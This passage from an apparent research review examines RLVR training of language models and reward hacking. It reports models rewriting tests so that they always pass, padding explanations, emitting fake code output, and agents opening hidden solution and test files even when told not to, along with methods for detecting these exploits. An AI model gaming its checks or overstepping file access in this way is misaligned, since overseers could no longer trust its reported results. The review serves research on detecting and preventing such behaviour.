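Aphale and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on programming problems for different numbers of epochs, then trained each version with GRPO for 400 steps. The table shows averages over three seeds, with pass rates in percent. The peak is the highest average score on checks during training, and the last two columns come from a more thorough evaluation of the same 40 test problems.

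| Epochs of fine-tuning | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | Pass@1 before | Peak pass@10 during | Pass@10 before | Pass@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1 | 80.6 | 66.3 | 59.7 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3 | 75.0 | 66.0 | 64.3 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 59.4 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3 | 60.8 | 67.5 | 56.6 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 55.3 |

The version with the best scores before GRPO had the worst scores afterward, which Aphale and Liu call *rank inversion*. Someone who followed the common practice of starting RLVR from the best fine-tuned checkpoint would have chosen the one that did worst after RLVR. It is less clear how much this matters, because the first and last versions differ by 32.5 points in peak score but only 4.4 points in final score, which is less than two problems on a 40-problem test.

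The proposed explanation is also incomplete. In one run, pass@1 for the longest-trained version had fallen to 2.0 percent by step 200, well below the threshold. Missing reward differences can explain why recovery was then difficult, but they can't easily explain why performance fell so far, since a zero gradient by itself doesn't change the model. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover momentum in the optimizer and weight decay contributed to the decline. Neither a KL penalty nor smoothing the fine-tuning targets prevented the collapse.

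A larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, started with pass@1 between 35 and 41 percent, far above the threshold, and showed no inversion. Its longest-trained version had an entropy of 0.185 nats, lower than the 0.227 nats of the Qwen version with the best peak score. Entropy may help in comparing checkpoints of one model, but these results don't support using one cutoff for all models.

### When is narrowing a fault?

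Some narrowing is part of becoming more accurate. A model that goes from solving a problem half the time to solving it 95 percent of the time gives far fewer wrong answers, so its answer entropy usually falls. Losing a correct method can also be harmless. Someone who wants to know 17 × 24 needs only one way to work it out. Rahman and colleagues found that diversity alone doesn't predict which models generalize best.

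Lost coverage matters when someone can use many attempts. A programmer can run 256 candidate programs against a good set of tests and keep one that passes, but a person with a medical question can't read 256 answers to find the right one. On OlympiadBench, 20 epochs of training with the reduced weight for right answers lowered pass@256 by 4.8 points and raised pass@1 by 10.0. Whether that training was worthwhile depends on how the model will be used. The last fifteen epochs of the ordinary run are easier to judge, since they raised pass@1 by only 0.4 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.6.

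The value of k at which the base model overtakes the trained one may be more informative than pass@256. The GRPO model that Chen and colleagues tested on MATH-500 led the base model by 84.6 to 83.8 percent with four attempts but already trailed by 86.6 to 88.2 percent with eight. Anyone who can reliably check eight answers would have done slightly better with the base model on those problems.

Producing fewer distinct correct solutions is a problem when people want alternatives, as in planning a schedule or choosing between designs. Pass@k can't detect this narrowing, because a model that always proposes the same valid schedule gets a perfect score. PCMD can detect it when a program can tell the solutions apart.

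If the model will get more RLVR, the most direct check is the share of rollout groups that contain both right and wrong answers. When that share is small, it also helps to know whether most of the other groups are entirely right or entirely wrong. The model needs harder problems if most are entirely right, and easier problems or a less specialized starting checkpoint if most are entirely wrong.

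## When does a model learn to exploit its verifier's mistakes?

If a verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, training can make those answers more common, because GRPO gives an accepted error the same advantage as a correct response in the same group. When this goes far enough, the reward rises while true correctness falls, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same problem with learned reward models, where stronger optimization could widen the gap between the learned reward and the intended one.

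### Random and persistent errors

Suppose a verifier accepts 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, at random. Right answers then earn 0.9 on average and wrong answers earn 0.2. GRPO's updates still favor right answers on average, but the difference in reward is 0.7 instead of 1. Gupta and Joshi write this factor as

J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

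and report that theory predicts slower learning when J is positive, none when it is zero, and collapse when it is negative. In one experiment they review, flipping the rewards on 40 percent of questions (J = 0.2) left Qwen2.5-7B at 72.02 percent on MATH-500, against 75.85 with clean rewards. At 50 percent, where J is zero, the model didn't learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 percent were flipped, although J was still 0.4, so the formula doesn't capture everything.

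Suppose the unit tests for a sorting function never include a list with repeated values. A program that drops duplicates but otherwise sorts correctly passes every time, so its average reward is 1, the same as a correct program's, however many times the model samples it. Because this verifier error is persistent, the policy can learn to write the faulty program.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added both kinds of error to a verifier for arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, nearly every rollout received the reward by about step 50. The advantages then vanished, and accuracy stopped improving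 at a mediocre level.

Another version of the verifier accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and mostly kept doing the arithmetic. When it was "python", they learned to write code they couldn't run, followed by made-up output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3 percent for "Certainly" and 0.6 percent for "python", compared with 85.6 percent for a sound verifier.

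To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger as the average true advantage of the responses that contain it. In a group of eight rollouts with four right answers, each right answer has a true advantage of 1 and each wrong answer has a true advantage of −1. If a phrase appears in one right answer and two wrong ones, its conditional advantage is −0.33. Egashira and colleagues tested many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while common phrases with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before causing harm.

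The verifier's overall error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start of training than one that accepted them on both sides, but training with it went worse. The one-sided errors probably pushed the models toward consistently overestimating or underestimating.

Verifiers that wrongly rejected correct answers did less damage. When one verifier rejected everything written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models improved at arithmetic after a delay.

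### When the hacked share grows

Moya and colleagues write p for the verifier's pass rate and q for the share of those passes that are hacked. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the true rate of correct answers is p(1 − q).

Suppose, with invented figures, that training raises p from 0.60 to 0.75 and q from 0.10 to 0.32. Correctness falls from 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 to 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.51. The change has two parts. Higher acceptance would have added 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135 if the hacked share had stayed the same, but the larger hacked share took away 0.75 × 0.22 = 0.165. Correctness would have held steady if q had risen only to 0.28. In continuous time, correctness falls whenever

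p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p)

The condition describes when hacking does harm but doesn't explain why q would rise. For that, let g, h and n be the directions in weight space that most increase the log-probability of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. In an idealized version of training with exact gradients, the log-odds of the hacked share, log(q/(1 − q)), change at the rate

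p(1 − p) · [(h − g)·(g − n) + q·|h − g|²]

The second term in the brackets is *hack bias*. The policy learns from its own samples, so errors that the verifier accepts contribute to the update in proportion to how often they occur. This term is never negative, and it grows with q, so hacking can lead to more hacking.

The first term is *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive when the changes that turn rejected responses into correct ones favor accepted errors even more. For example, if correct explanations tend to be longer than rejected ones, and accepted errors are longer still, training that favors length will raise the hacked share. Leakage can also be negative and outweigh hack bias.

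In the simplest case, the policy chooses between three responses, each with its own adjustable score: one correct, one accepted error and one rejected. The log-odds of the hacked share then change at the rate (1 − p)(p_H − p_G), where p_H is the probability of the accepted error and p_G that of the correct response. The hacked share therefore grows only if the error is already more common than the correct response. The same crowding-out makes a policy lose its rarer solutions, but here it helps the user when the error is the rarer response. With p = 0.60 and q = 0.10, the correct response has probability 0.54 and the error 0.06, so the hacked share would shrink instead of rising to 0.32.

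The protection weakens when many solutions are correct. Suppose the policy spreads the 0.54 evenly over ten correct solutions and puts all 0.06 on a single error. Each score rises in proportion to its own probability, so the score of the error, which has probability 0.06, rises faster than the score of each correct solution, which has probability 0.054. A single error can therefore outgrow a large but varied set of correct solutions. This extension of the example isn't in the paper, but it follows from the same equations.

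Responses in a neural network also share weights, so neither version of the example can reliably predict what will happen. Moya and colleagues simulated a one-step choice problem with shared features, starting the hacked share q at three different values. Correctness improved when q started at 0.1, improved and then declined when it started at 0.3, and declined from the start when it started at 0.5.

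They then trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The researchers had set this up to happen, since the earlier fine-tuning data contained as many accepted errors as correct answers. So the result shows that almost all of a model's rewarded answers can be wrong, but it doesn't tell us how often this happens with ordinary verifiers. (They also prove that nothing in the training log alone can reveal which accepted answers are wrong.)

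### A test suite with real holes

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied verifier errors that no one had planted. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 generated tests to each. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems in two arms. The *leaky* arm used the original tests as its reward, and the *hardened* arm used only the extra tests. The arms were otherwise identical, with five random seeds per arm and 400 GRPO steps per run. Zhang *preregistered* the main comparisons, fixing the analysis before collecting the data.

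The leaky arm earned 8.37 points more training reward than the hardened arm. When Zhang scored both arms with the extra tests on 292 held-out problems, the hardened arm was ahead by only 0.20 points, with a 95 percent upper bound of 0.75. In terms of the four numbers, the leaky tests inflated A without measurably lowering C.

The upper bound looks less reassuring given how little the models learned. Both arms gained only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 on the others, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the improvement. Training that changes a model this little also gives it little opportunity to learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

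Some of the extra tests are themselves faulty, so a correct program can fail them. Zhang used written, human-approved rules to classify all 2,821 programs that earned a reward in the leaky arm but failed the extra tests. About 48 percent were actually wrong, with an interval from 36 to 61 percent. The estimate started at 69 percent and fell as the audit found more faults in the extra tests. Programs that failed the extra tests made up about 15 percent of rewarded rollouts, so around 7 percent of rewarded rollouts were true hacks.

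Programs that failed the extra tests made up 14.5 percent of rewarded rollouts in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last, a difference too small to establish a trend. Training did put some pressure on the model to write such programs, because in about 12 percent of the groups with any accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests and received all the positive advantage. Zhang also trained two other small models for 800 steps and again found no growth, although for one of them the statistical test would have missed a four-point rise more than half the time.

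Zhang argues that the leaky tests select mistakes the model already makes and that training doesn't teach it new ones. On 9 of 11 problems where the same errors kept earning rewards, the characteristic wrong output made up at least as large a share of accepted errors for untrained models as for trained ones. On the largest of these problems, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on a single program.

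Before training, Zhang had also located the leaks with a *static audit*:

1. Sample 16 programs per problem from the untrained model.
2. Run each program on both sets of tests.
3. Among the programs that pass the original tests, compute the fraction that fail the extra ones.

This fraction predicted where the leaky arm would earn undeserved rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across 216 problems (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). The correlations in the other two model families were 0.81 and 0.70. On training problems that the audit flagged, 45.9 percent of rewarded rollouts failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the rest.

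The correlation is high partly because the policy changed so little. The audit measures the untrained model's mistakes, so it works as long as the trained model keeps making the same ones, but it can't detect an exploit that first appears during training. It also locates undeserved reward better than it predicts damage. On held-out problems with leaky tests, the hardened arm did 1.6 points better with the Qwen model but 1.4 points worse with a DeepSeek model.

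### Training with an exact score alongside

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can grade the explanation as well as the answer, to see exactly when reward and true performance separate. The model sees a request described by ten features and a rule-based decision to allow or block it, and must cite the features that caused the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features matter. The true score combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (the share of the needed features that the model cites).

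They trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on several flawed rewards and recorded the true score throughout. One flawed reward, the *sufficiency proxy*, checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Suppose three features matter and the model cites them plus five others. The sufficiency proxy gives full marks, but the true score is only 0.55 because precision is 3/8 and recall is 1.

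| Reward used in training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.731 |
| Exact score | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.692 |
| Random misreading, 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Random misreading, 15% of features | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Rules with one missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |

In the first sufficiency run, the proxy score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with more features. The average number cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 with one seed and from 5.1 to 8.6 with the other, while the explanations got slightly shorter.

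The verifier with a missing rule scored explanations about 0.3 too low and did no visible harm. It still ranked them in nearly the right order, and GRPO mostly uses the order. Frequent random errors did as much damage as the exploit. With ten features, misreading each one 15 percent of the time affects about 80 percent of explanations. So random errors don't always average out, at least over 150 steps. But the noisy verifier's scores were lower than the true ones, so its reward curve didn't falsely suggest success, as the sufficiency proxy's did.

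Arunkumar and colleagues propose their own audit, which is run before training. It estimates how often a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations (its *selection error*) and whether its scores are too high or too low on average. The sufficiency proxy had a selection error of 0.208 and scored too high. For the same amount of selection error reaching the updates, verifiers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. In a second implementation the ratio was 3.2, but the interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

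The amount of damage was also hard to reproduce. Compared with training on the exact score, training on the sufficiency proxy lowered performance by about 0.22 in the original runs. In ten runs with the second implementation, the drop was between 0.02 and 0.10, and in three of these it was within two standard errors of zero. Differences in numerical precision and in the number of trainable weights didn't explain the discrepancy. But in one model, Phi-3.5-mini, starting from a better fine-tuned version increased the drop from 0.017 to 0.087, so a model may need some competence before it can exploit a verifier.

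### Weak and strong graders

For open-ended questions, the verifier is often another language model that marks a response against a checklist. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they had three frontier models re-mark the checklist items for which the trained model had newly gained credit. They counted a credit as incorrect only if all three rejected it.

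Under the weak grader, the share of new credits that went to incorrect answers rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. The share in medicine also rose by about 25 points under the weak grader for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

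The measure could rise without the model learning to exploit anything. Suppose the grader mistakenly gives 64 new credits in every interval, while the number of deserved ones falls from 100 to 34 because the model has stopped improving. The incorrect share would rise from 39 to 65 percent with no increase in mistakes. HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, offers better evidence of real harm. Under the weak grader, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the strong grader, it kept improving. Each configuration had a single training run, so some of this difference could be chance.

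A strong grader didn't fully solve the problem either. When three frontier models compared responses without the checklist, they preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the strong grader on 78.4 percent of medical prompts. The grader had applied the checklist fairly well, but the checklist didn't fully describe a good answer. About 90 percent of its weight rewarded including something, and little of it penalized errors or padding.

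### Learning to rewrite the test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a more direct way to cheat. The task is the Countdown number puzzle, but the model submits both a solution file and a test file. It can solve the puzzle, change the target in the solution file, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The training reward depends on the submitted test. A separate program checks responses against the original puzzle, so the researchers know exactly how many accepted responses are wrong.

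Of eight models trained with RLVR alone, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. In a second experiment, the other six were fine-tuned before RLVR on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. All of these solutions had passed the test, about 1.2 percent of them by cheating. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. But during RLVR, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began to cheat within 100 steps and eventually did so in 80 to 90 percent of rollouts. Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the same solutions, stayed near zero.

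When the researchers removed the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never cheated during RLVR and solved about 78 percent of puzzles honestly. This is strong evidence that the examples caused the cheating. They also seem to have taught the model a particular way to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned with the examples nearly always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat from RLVR alone, always changed the target.

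The proportion of cheating examples in the fine-tuning set mattered more than their number. The full set contained about 187 of them, and after training on it Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20 percent of the time. A smaller set of 2,000 examples with 5 percent cheating contained only 100, but the same model ended up cheating in about 80 percent of rollouts. The comparison is rough because the amount of fine-tuning also differed.

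The cheating carried over to other programming problems. After both stages of training, a monitoring model judged that 38 percent of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests were cheating, up from 3 percent. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzle environment with a set of demonstrations in which 10 percent cheated, and there too a model trained only on the test result quickly learned to cheat.

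### What explains the different results?

In Zhang's experiment, the number of errors that the verifier accepted stayed steady for hundreds of steps, while the exploits in the other experiments spread quickly. The table compares the main cases.

| Experiment | Parameters (billions) | Training | What the verifier wrongly accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 1 to 1.5 | 400 to 800 steps | Particular wrong programs for particular problems | No growth in their share |
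| Moya and colleagues | 0.5 | 20 rounds | Copying a wrong hint | 2.2% correct at the end |
| Egashira and colleagues, "python" | 1.7 and 7 | 500 steps | Any response containing the word | Accuracy collapses |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | 4 | 150 steps | Explanations padded with extra features | True score falls |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, weak grader | 7 to 32 | 450 steps or more | Partial or vague answers | Incorrect share of new credits rises |
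| Khalifa and colleagues, after fine-tuning | 7 and 8 | Cheating begins within 100 steps | A rewritten test | 80 to 90% of rollouts cheat |

Model size doesn't explain the difference by itself. A 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to copy wrong hints, and the 7-billion and 32-billion models in the rubric study behaved similarly. Size might still matter where an exploit is hard to discover. Training length is an even weaker explanation, because most of the exploits appeared in fewer steps than Zhang's shortest runs. The step counts aren't fully comparable, since batch sizes and learning rates differ, but Zhang's 800-step runs make it unlikely that at least one of the models simply needed more training to start exploiting errors.

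How often a model produces an exploit before training can't fully explain whether it learns to rely on it, though the analysis by Moya and colleagues and the trigger experiments both suggest that a higher initial frequency makes this more likely. Zhang's models already produced the errors that the leaky tests rewarded before training, and the hacked share stayed the same. In Countdown-Code, the fine-tuned models hardly ever cheated at first, but two of them ended up cheating most of the time.

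The most plausible remaining difference is whether one trick works on many problems. Rewriting the tests works on any puzzle, and padding works on any explanation, but a program that mishandles repeated values earns a reward only where the tests fail to check for them. When training reinforces a general trick on one problem, the trick becomes more likely on all the others, where it earns the reward again. An error specific to one problem is reinforced only there, and it may not become more common even there if it takes many different forms, as Zhang's 55 wrong programs did. A general trick also has the advantage that let the single error in the earlier example outgrow ten separate correct solutions.

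Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that persistent errors do the most harm when the policy can find and reproduce them. They put Zhang's leaky tests among the errors that the policy can't exploit. This distinction is useful but risks being circular, because so far the main evidence that a policy can't exploit an error is that it didn't. But one can check before training whether a trick works on many problems.

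The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation. Zhang's model could also earn plenty of reward with correct programs, since it passed the extra tests on about half of its rollouts, and wrong programs were no easier to write than right ones. Egashira and colleagues' word-trigger design would allow a cleaner test. In one arm, the verifier would accept any response containing a particular word, the same for every problem. In the other, each problem would have its own word, which the untrained model used as often as the shared word, and training would repeat the problems enough times for the model to learn the words. If only the first arm collapsed, how widely a trick works would matter more than how often the verifier is wrong.

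## How can exploitation of the verifier be detected?

In most of the experiments on exploits, the researchers had a second check that was more accurate than the verifier, so they could count the accepted errors directly. Someone training a model on a real task usually has only the verifier and the log of the run. (If a better check were cheap enough to run on every answer, it would be the verifier.)

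### Why the training log isn't enough

Moya and colleagues prove that the log by itself can't guarantee detection. Their proof compares two training runs that differ only in what counts as a correct answer. Suppose again that the unit tests for a sorting function never include repeated values. On the first reading of the task, nobody cares what happens to repeats, so every accepted program is correct. On the second, a program has to keep them, so one that drops duplicates is an accepted error. The argument then has four steps:

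1. Both runs start from the same weights and use the same random numbers, so they draw the same problem and sample the same rollouts.
2. The tests are the same on both readings, so the verdicts are the same, and so is the update to the policy.
3. The next training step therefore starts from identical models, and the same reasoning applies to it and to every later step. The two logs match exactly.
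4. A detector that uses only the log gives the same result for both runs. An alarm is false on the first reading, and silence misses the errors on the second.

Randomizing the detector doesn't help, because its chance of catching the errors under the second reading still equals its chance of a false alarm under the first.

Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. For example, a task might be interpreted as requiring programs to keep repeats or to drop them. The logs are the same under both interpretations, but each accepted program is right under one and wrong under the other, so any label a detector gives it is wrong under one of them. For the same reason, no correction based on the log is guaranteed to work, because one that makes errors rarer under one interpretation makes correct programs rarer under the other.

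The log in this argument includes every prompt, response, verdict, token probability and gradient. Reward curves and entropy can be computed from the log, so they add no information, and a longer run only produces more evidence of the same kind. The proof assumes that the verifier stays fixed and never rejects a correct answer, that training receives no other information about correctness, and that both readings of the task remain possible. Allowing the verifier to reject correct answers only adds more possible readings.

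Of the conditions on the readings, people can change only the last. A programmer who reads the log and knows what sorting means can rule out the first reading at once. The runs by Arunkumar and colleagues in which a model learned to pad its explanations are another example. Within the first third of training, the number of features the model cited diverged from that of most other runs, while the length of its explanations looked normal. The number of features is easy to plot from the log, but a reader can recognize the fault only by knowing that the extra features don't affect the decision. Every detector that works has to use some such knowledge from outside the verifier, and detectors differ mainly in which knowledge they use.

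### Renaming the objects

For some problems, a correct answer should stay correct when the problem is changed in a certain way. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses such changes to test whether models find general rules. In its tasks, a model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must state a rule that explains their directions. In the simplest case, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good rule is "a train goes east if it has a red car." But a verifier that only checks whether the rule gives each train the right direction also accepts "train0 goes east", which doesn't explain why.

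*Isomorphic perturbation testing* checks the same answer twice, first on the original problem and then on a copy in which the trains and cars have new names but the same colors and directions. For example, train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2. The rule about red cars passes both checks, but the answer about train0 fails the second because the copy has no train0. An answer that passes only the first check is a *shortcut*.

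The test needs only the model's answer, so it also works on commercial models whose weights and reasoning are hidden. Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 tasks in four tiers of difficulty. The middle column below shows the results averaged over the tiers.

| Model | Tasks solved with a real rule (%) | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 80 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 68 | 32 |
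| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 55 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 47 | 368 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 39 | 13 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 45 | 0 |
| Olmo-3 7B | 12 | 0 |
| Eight models classed as having no RLVR | 28 to 60 | 0 each |

(The count of 84 comes from the paper's text. Its detailed results add up to 83.)

The shortcuts are common enough to change which model ranks higher. A verifier that checked only the directions would pass GPT-5-nano on about 84 percent of the tasks and GPT-5 on about 82 percent, although GPT-5 found a real rule far more often. About 44 percent of GPT-5-nano's accepted answers would be errors.

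Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, but their comparison between models is fairly weak evidence for this. They had to presume which OpenAI models had RLVR. The models also differ in size, data and how long they reason. Reasoning length matters, since GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at low effort and 84 at high effort, presumably with the same weights. Some of the models without RLVR may therefore have avoided shortcuts because they don't reason for long. All three Olmo models are publicly known to have had RLVR, yet two of them took no shortcuts. The third, Olmo-3.1, had a longer RLVR stage than Olmo-3 and took 13.

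A controlled training run avoids these problems. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model for about 500 steps each, changing only the verifier. One copy earned reward for getting the original trains right, and the other for getting the renamed trains right. In the first run, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original trains kept climbing while the score on the renamed trains leveled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the weak verifier caused the shortcuts, though it comes from one model and one run per verifier.

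The near-zero gap in the second run doesn't prove that the model always found general rules. A model could describe each eastbound train by its full list of colors and shapes instead of by its name, and that answer would still pass after renaming even though it contains no general rule. Renaming detects only the shortcuts that depend on names, and training on the renamed problems removes the incentive for only those shortcuts.

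### Hidden tests

Programs have no objects to rename, but we can run them on inputs that the verifier didn't use. Each of these hidden tests adds a little information about correctness because it specifies the right output for one more input.

Hidden tests can be wrong too. In Zhang's main experiment, about half of the programs flagged by the larger test suite were really faulty. In the two other model families, the shares were 45 and 63 percent. On 313 of 378 problems, the larger suite shared no tests with the original, so a program could pass either suite and fail the other.

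In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) measured how much hidden tests miss. They gave coding agents hard programming problems with visible test files, and held back up to ten tests per problem. On 145 clearly stated problems, about 70 of Claude Sonnet 4's programs passed the visible tests, and the hidden tests rejected six of these. One of the six had the expected outputs written into it, three used rules of thumb that worked for only some inputs, and two were honest attempts. The hidden tests missed three other programs that used rules of thumb, because the whole test suite covered those problems poorly.

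Gabor and colleagues count the two honest attempts as false alarms, since they were looking for cheating. For RLVR, the intention makes no difference. If an honest program passes the visible tests and is wrong, training reinforces it like any other accepted error. (If it failed a hidden test only because it was slow, that depends on whether the task required speed.)

### Testing the verifier before training

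Developers can also look for errors in the verifier before there is a policy to exploit them. Fuzzing, a standard software testing method, feeds a program many deliberately awkward inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to verifiers by generating answers whose correctness is known in advance and recording which wrong ones the verifier accepts.

Ray first tested verifiers with deliberate bugs. The mathematics checker accepted 83 percent of the wrong answers, the checker for structured commands to other software 87 percent, and the code checker 56 percent. Stricter versions accepted none. The same person chose the bugs, the wrong answers and the fixes, so these results are weaker evidence than they may seem. The percentages also depend on which wrong answers the fuzzer generates, so they don't predict how often a model would produce such answers.

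The test of existing software is more informative. Math-Verify, an open-source answer checker, accepted all 40 correct answers and 10 of 60 wrong ones. Those ten mentioned the right value without marking it as the final answer, and some users might reasonably accept them. A stricter checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted the 40 correct answers and none of the wrong ones. It accepted fewer answers only because it rejected those ten, though Ray presents its lower acceptance rate as a drawback of strictness. A third tool rejected all 80 wrong commands only because it couldn't parse any of them, so a false-positive rate of zero can mean that a checker never examined the answers.

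Ray ran a simple search over answer templates, without training a language model, and showed how quickly feedback can lead to an exploit. With the faulty mathematics checker, the search found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials. In a longer search, the average reward reached 0.97, but a stricter check accepted only 15 percent of the answers.

Similar tests can show that a verifier misses what matters. In the audit by Arunkumar and colleagues, a verifier that checked only the final decision preferred the worse explanation 50.4 percent of the time, no better than chance. The static audit of test suites described earlier uses the same principle but takes its wrong answers from the untrained model.

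All these methods are limited because they only test errors that a person or model has already produced. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, tests its verifier on reference solutions altered in ways known to keep them valid or make them invalid. During reinforcement learning with an early version of that verifier, the agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complicated code-like text, which led the judging model to accept wrong results. Adding a style check stopped this. Fuzzing before training can remove the easy exploits, but the policy will keep exploring for hundreds of training steps afterwards.

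### Planted exploits

Another approach is to plant an exploit and record which models use it. Because the exploit's location is known in advance, a program can detect its use without judging the answer. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added such exploits to text-based games, for instance by leaving the solution in a file the model could find. Twelve models used a planted exploit in 17 percent of trials on average.

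Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, did the same for 89 realistic programming and system administration tasks. They put the reference solution and the tests in a separate directory and logged every access to these files. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5 percent of runs. A general request to avoid unintended solutions lowered this rate to 15.9 percent, and telling the model not to open solution or test files lowered it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in 47.7 percent of runs with no warning and 59.8 percent with the general request. It still opened them in 16.3 percent of runs when the prompt forbade reading the directory.

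These detectors almost never report access that didn't happen, but they detect only the planted exploits, so the rates are lower bounds on all exploitation. Access also isn't always cheating. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read a test file, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without it. A model that copies the reference solution submits a working program, which isn't an accepted error as defined here, but the damage appears later, on tasks with no solution to copy.

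A low rate on one such test is weak evidence about other exploits. In the games, GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited a planted bug in 28 percent of trials. The terminal study also ran four of its models on two other benchmarks. All four cheated on 78 to 100 percent of tasks in the benchmark that can only be passed by cheating, but on at most 2 percent in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 used the planted exploits most often but cheated least on the tasks that can only be passed by cheating.

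Both studies tested finished models. The Countdown-Code experiments applied the same idea during RLVR, where a known exploit gave an exact count of cheating at every stage. But a model can learn to cheat from a planted exploit that earns the reward, so anyone who adds one to a real training run should withhold the reward from rollouts that use it.

### How early does the answer appear?

When the exploit is unknown, one can look for a typical side effect. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, assume that exploiting the verifier takes less reasoning than solving the task. Their method, TRACE, cuts off the written reasoning at several points, makes the model answer immediately and records the average reward at each point. The score is the area under the curve of average reward against cutoff point.

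As an invented example, suppose TRACE cuts the reasoning at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of its length. A model that works out the answer might earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, for a score of 0.32, the mean of the five. A model that found the answer hidden in the prompt might earn 0.8 at the first cut and 1 at the rest, for a score of 0.96, even if its written reasoning looks thorough. TRACE flags a response if its score is higher than the average score of the model before RLVR.

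This method uses only the policy and the verifier's reward, so the proof by Moya and colleagues applies to it in full. It works only under the assumptions that exploits are quick and that the starting model didn't use them. Easy problems and multiple-choice questions also allow early answers, and a model that keeps writing after it has reached the answer gets a high score from the detector without cheating.

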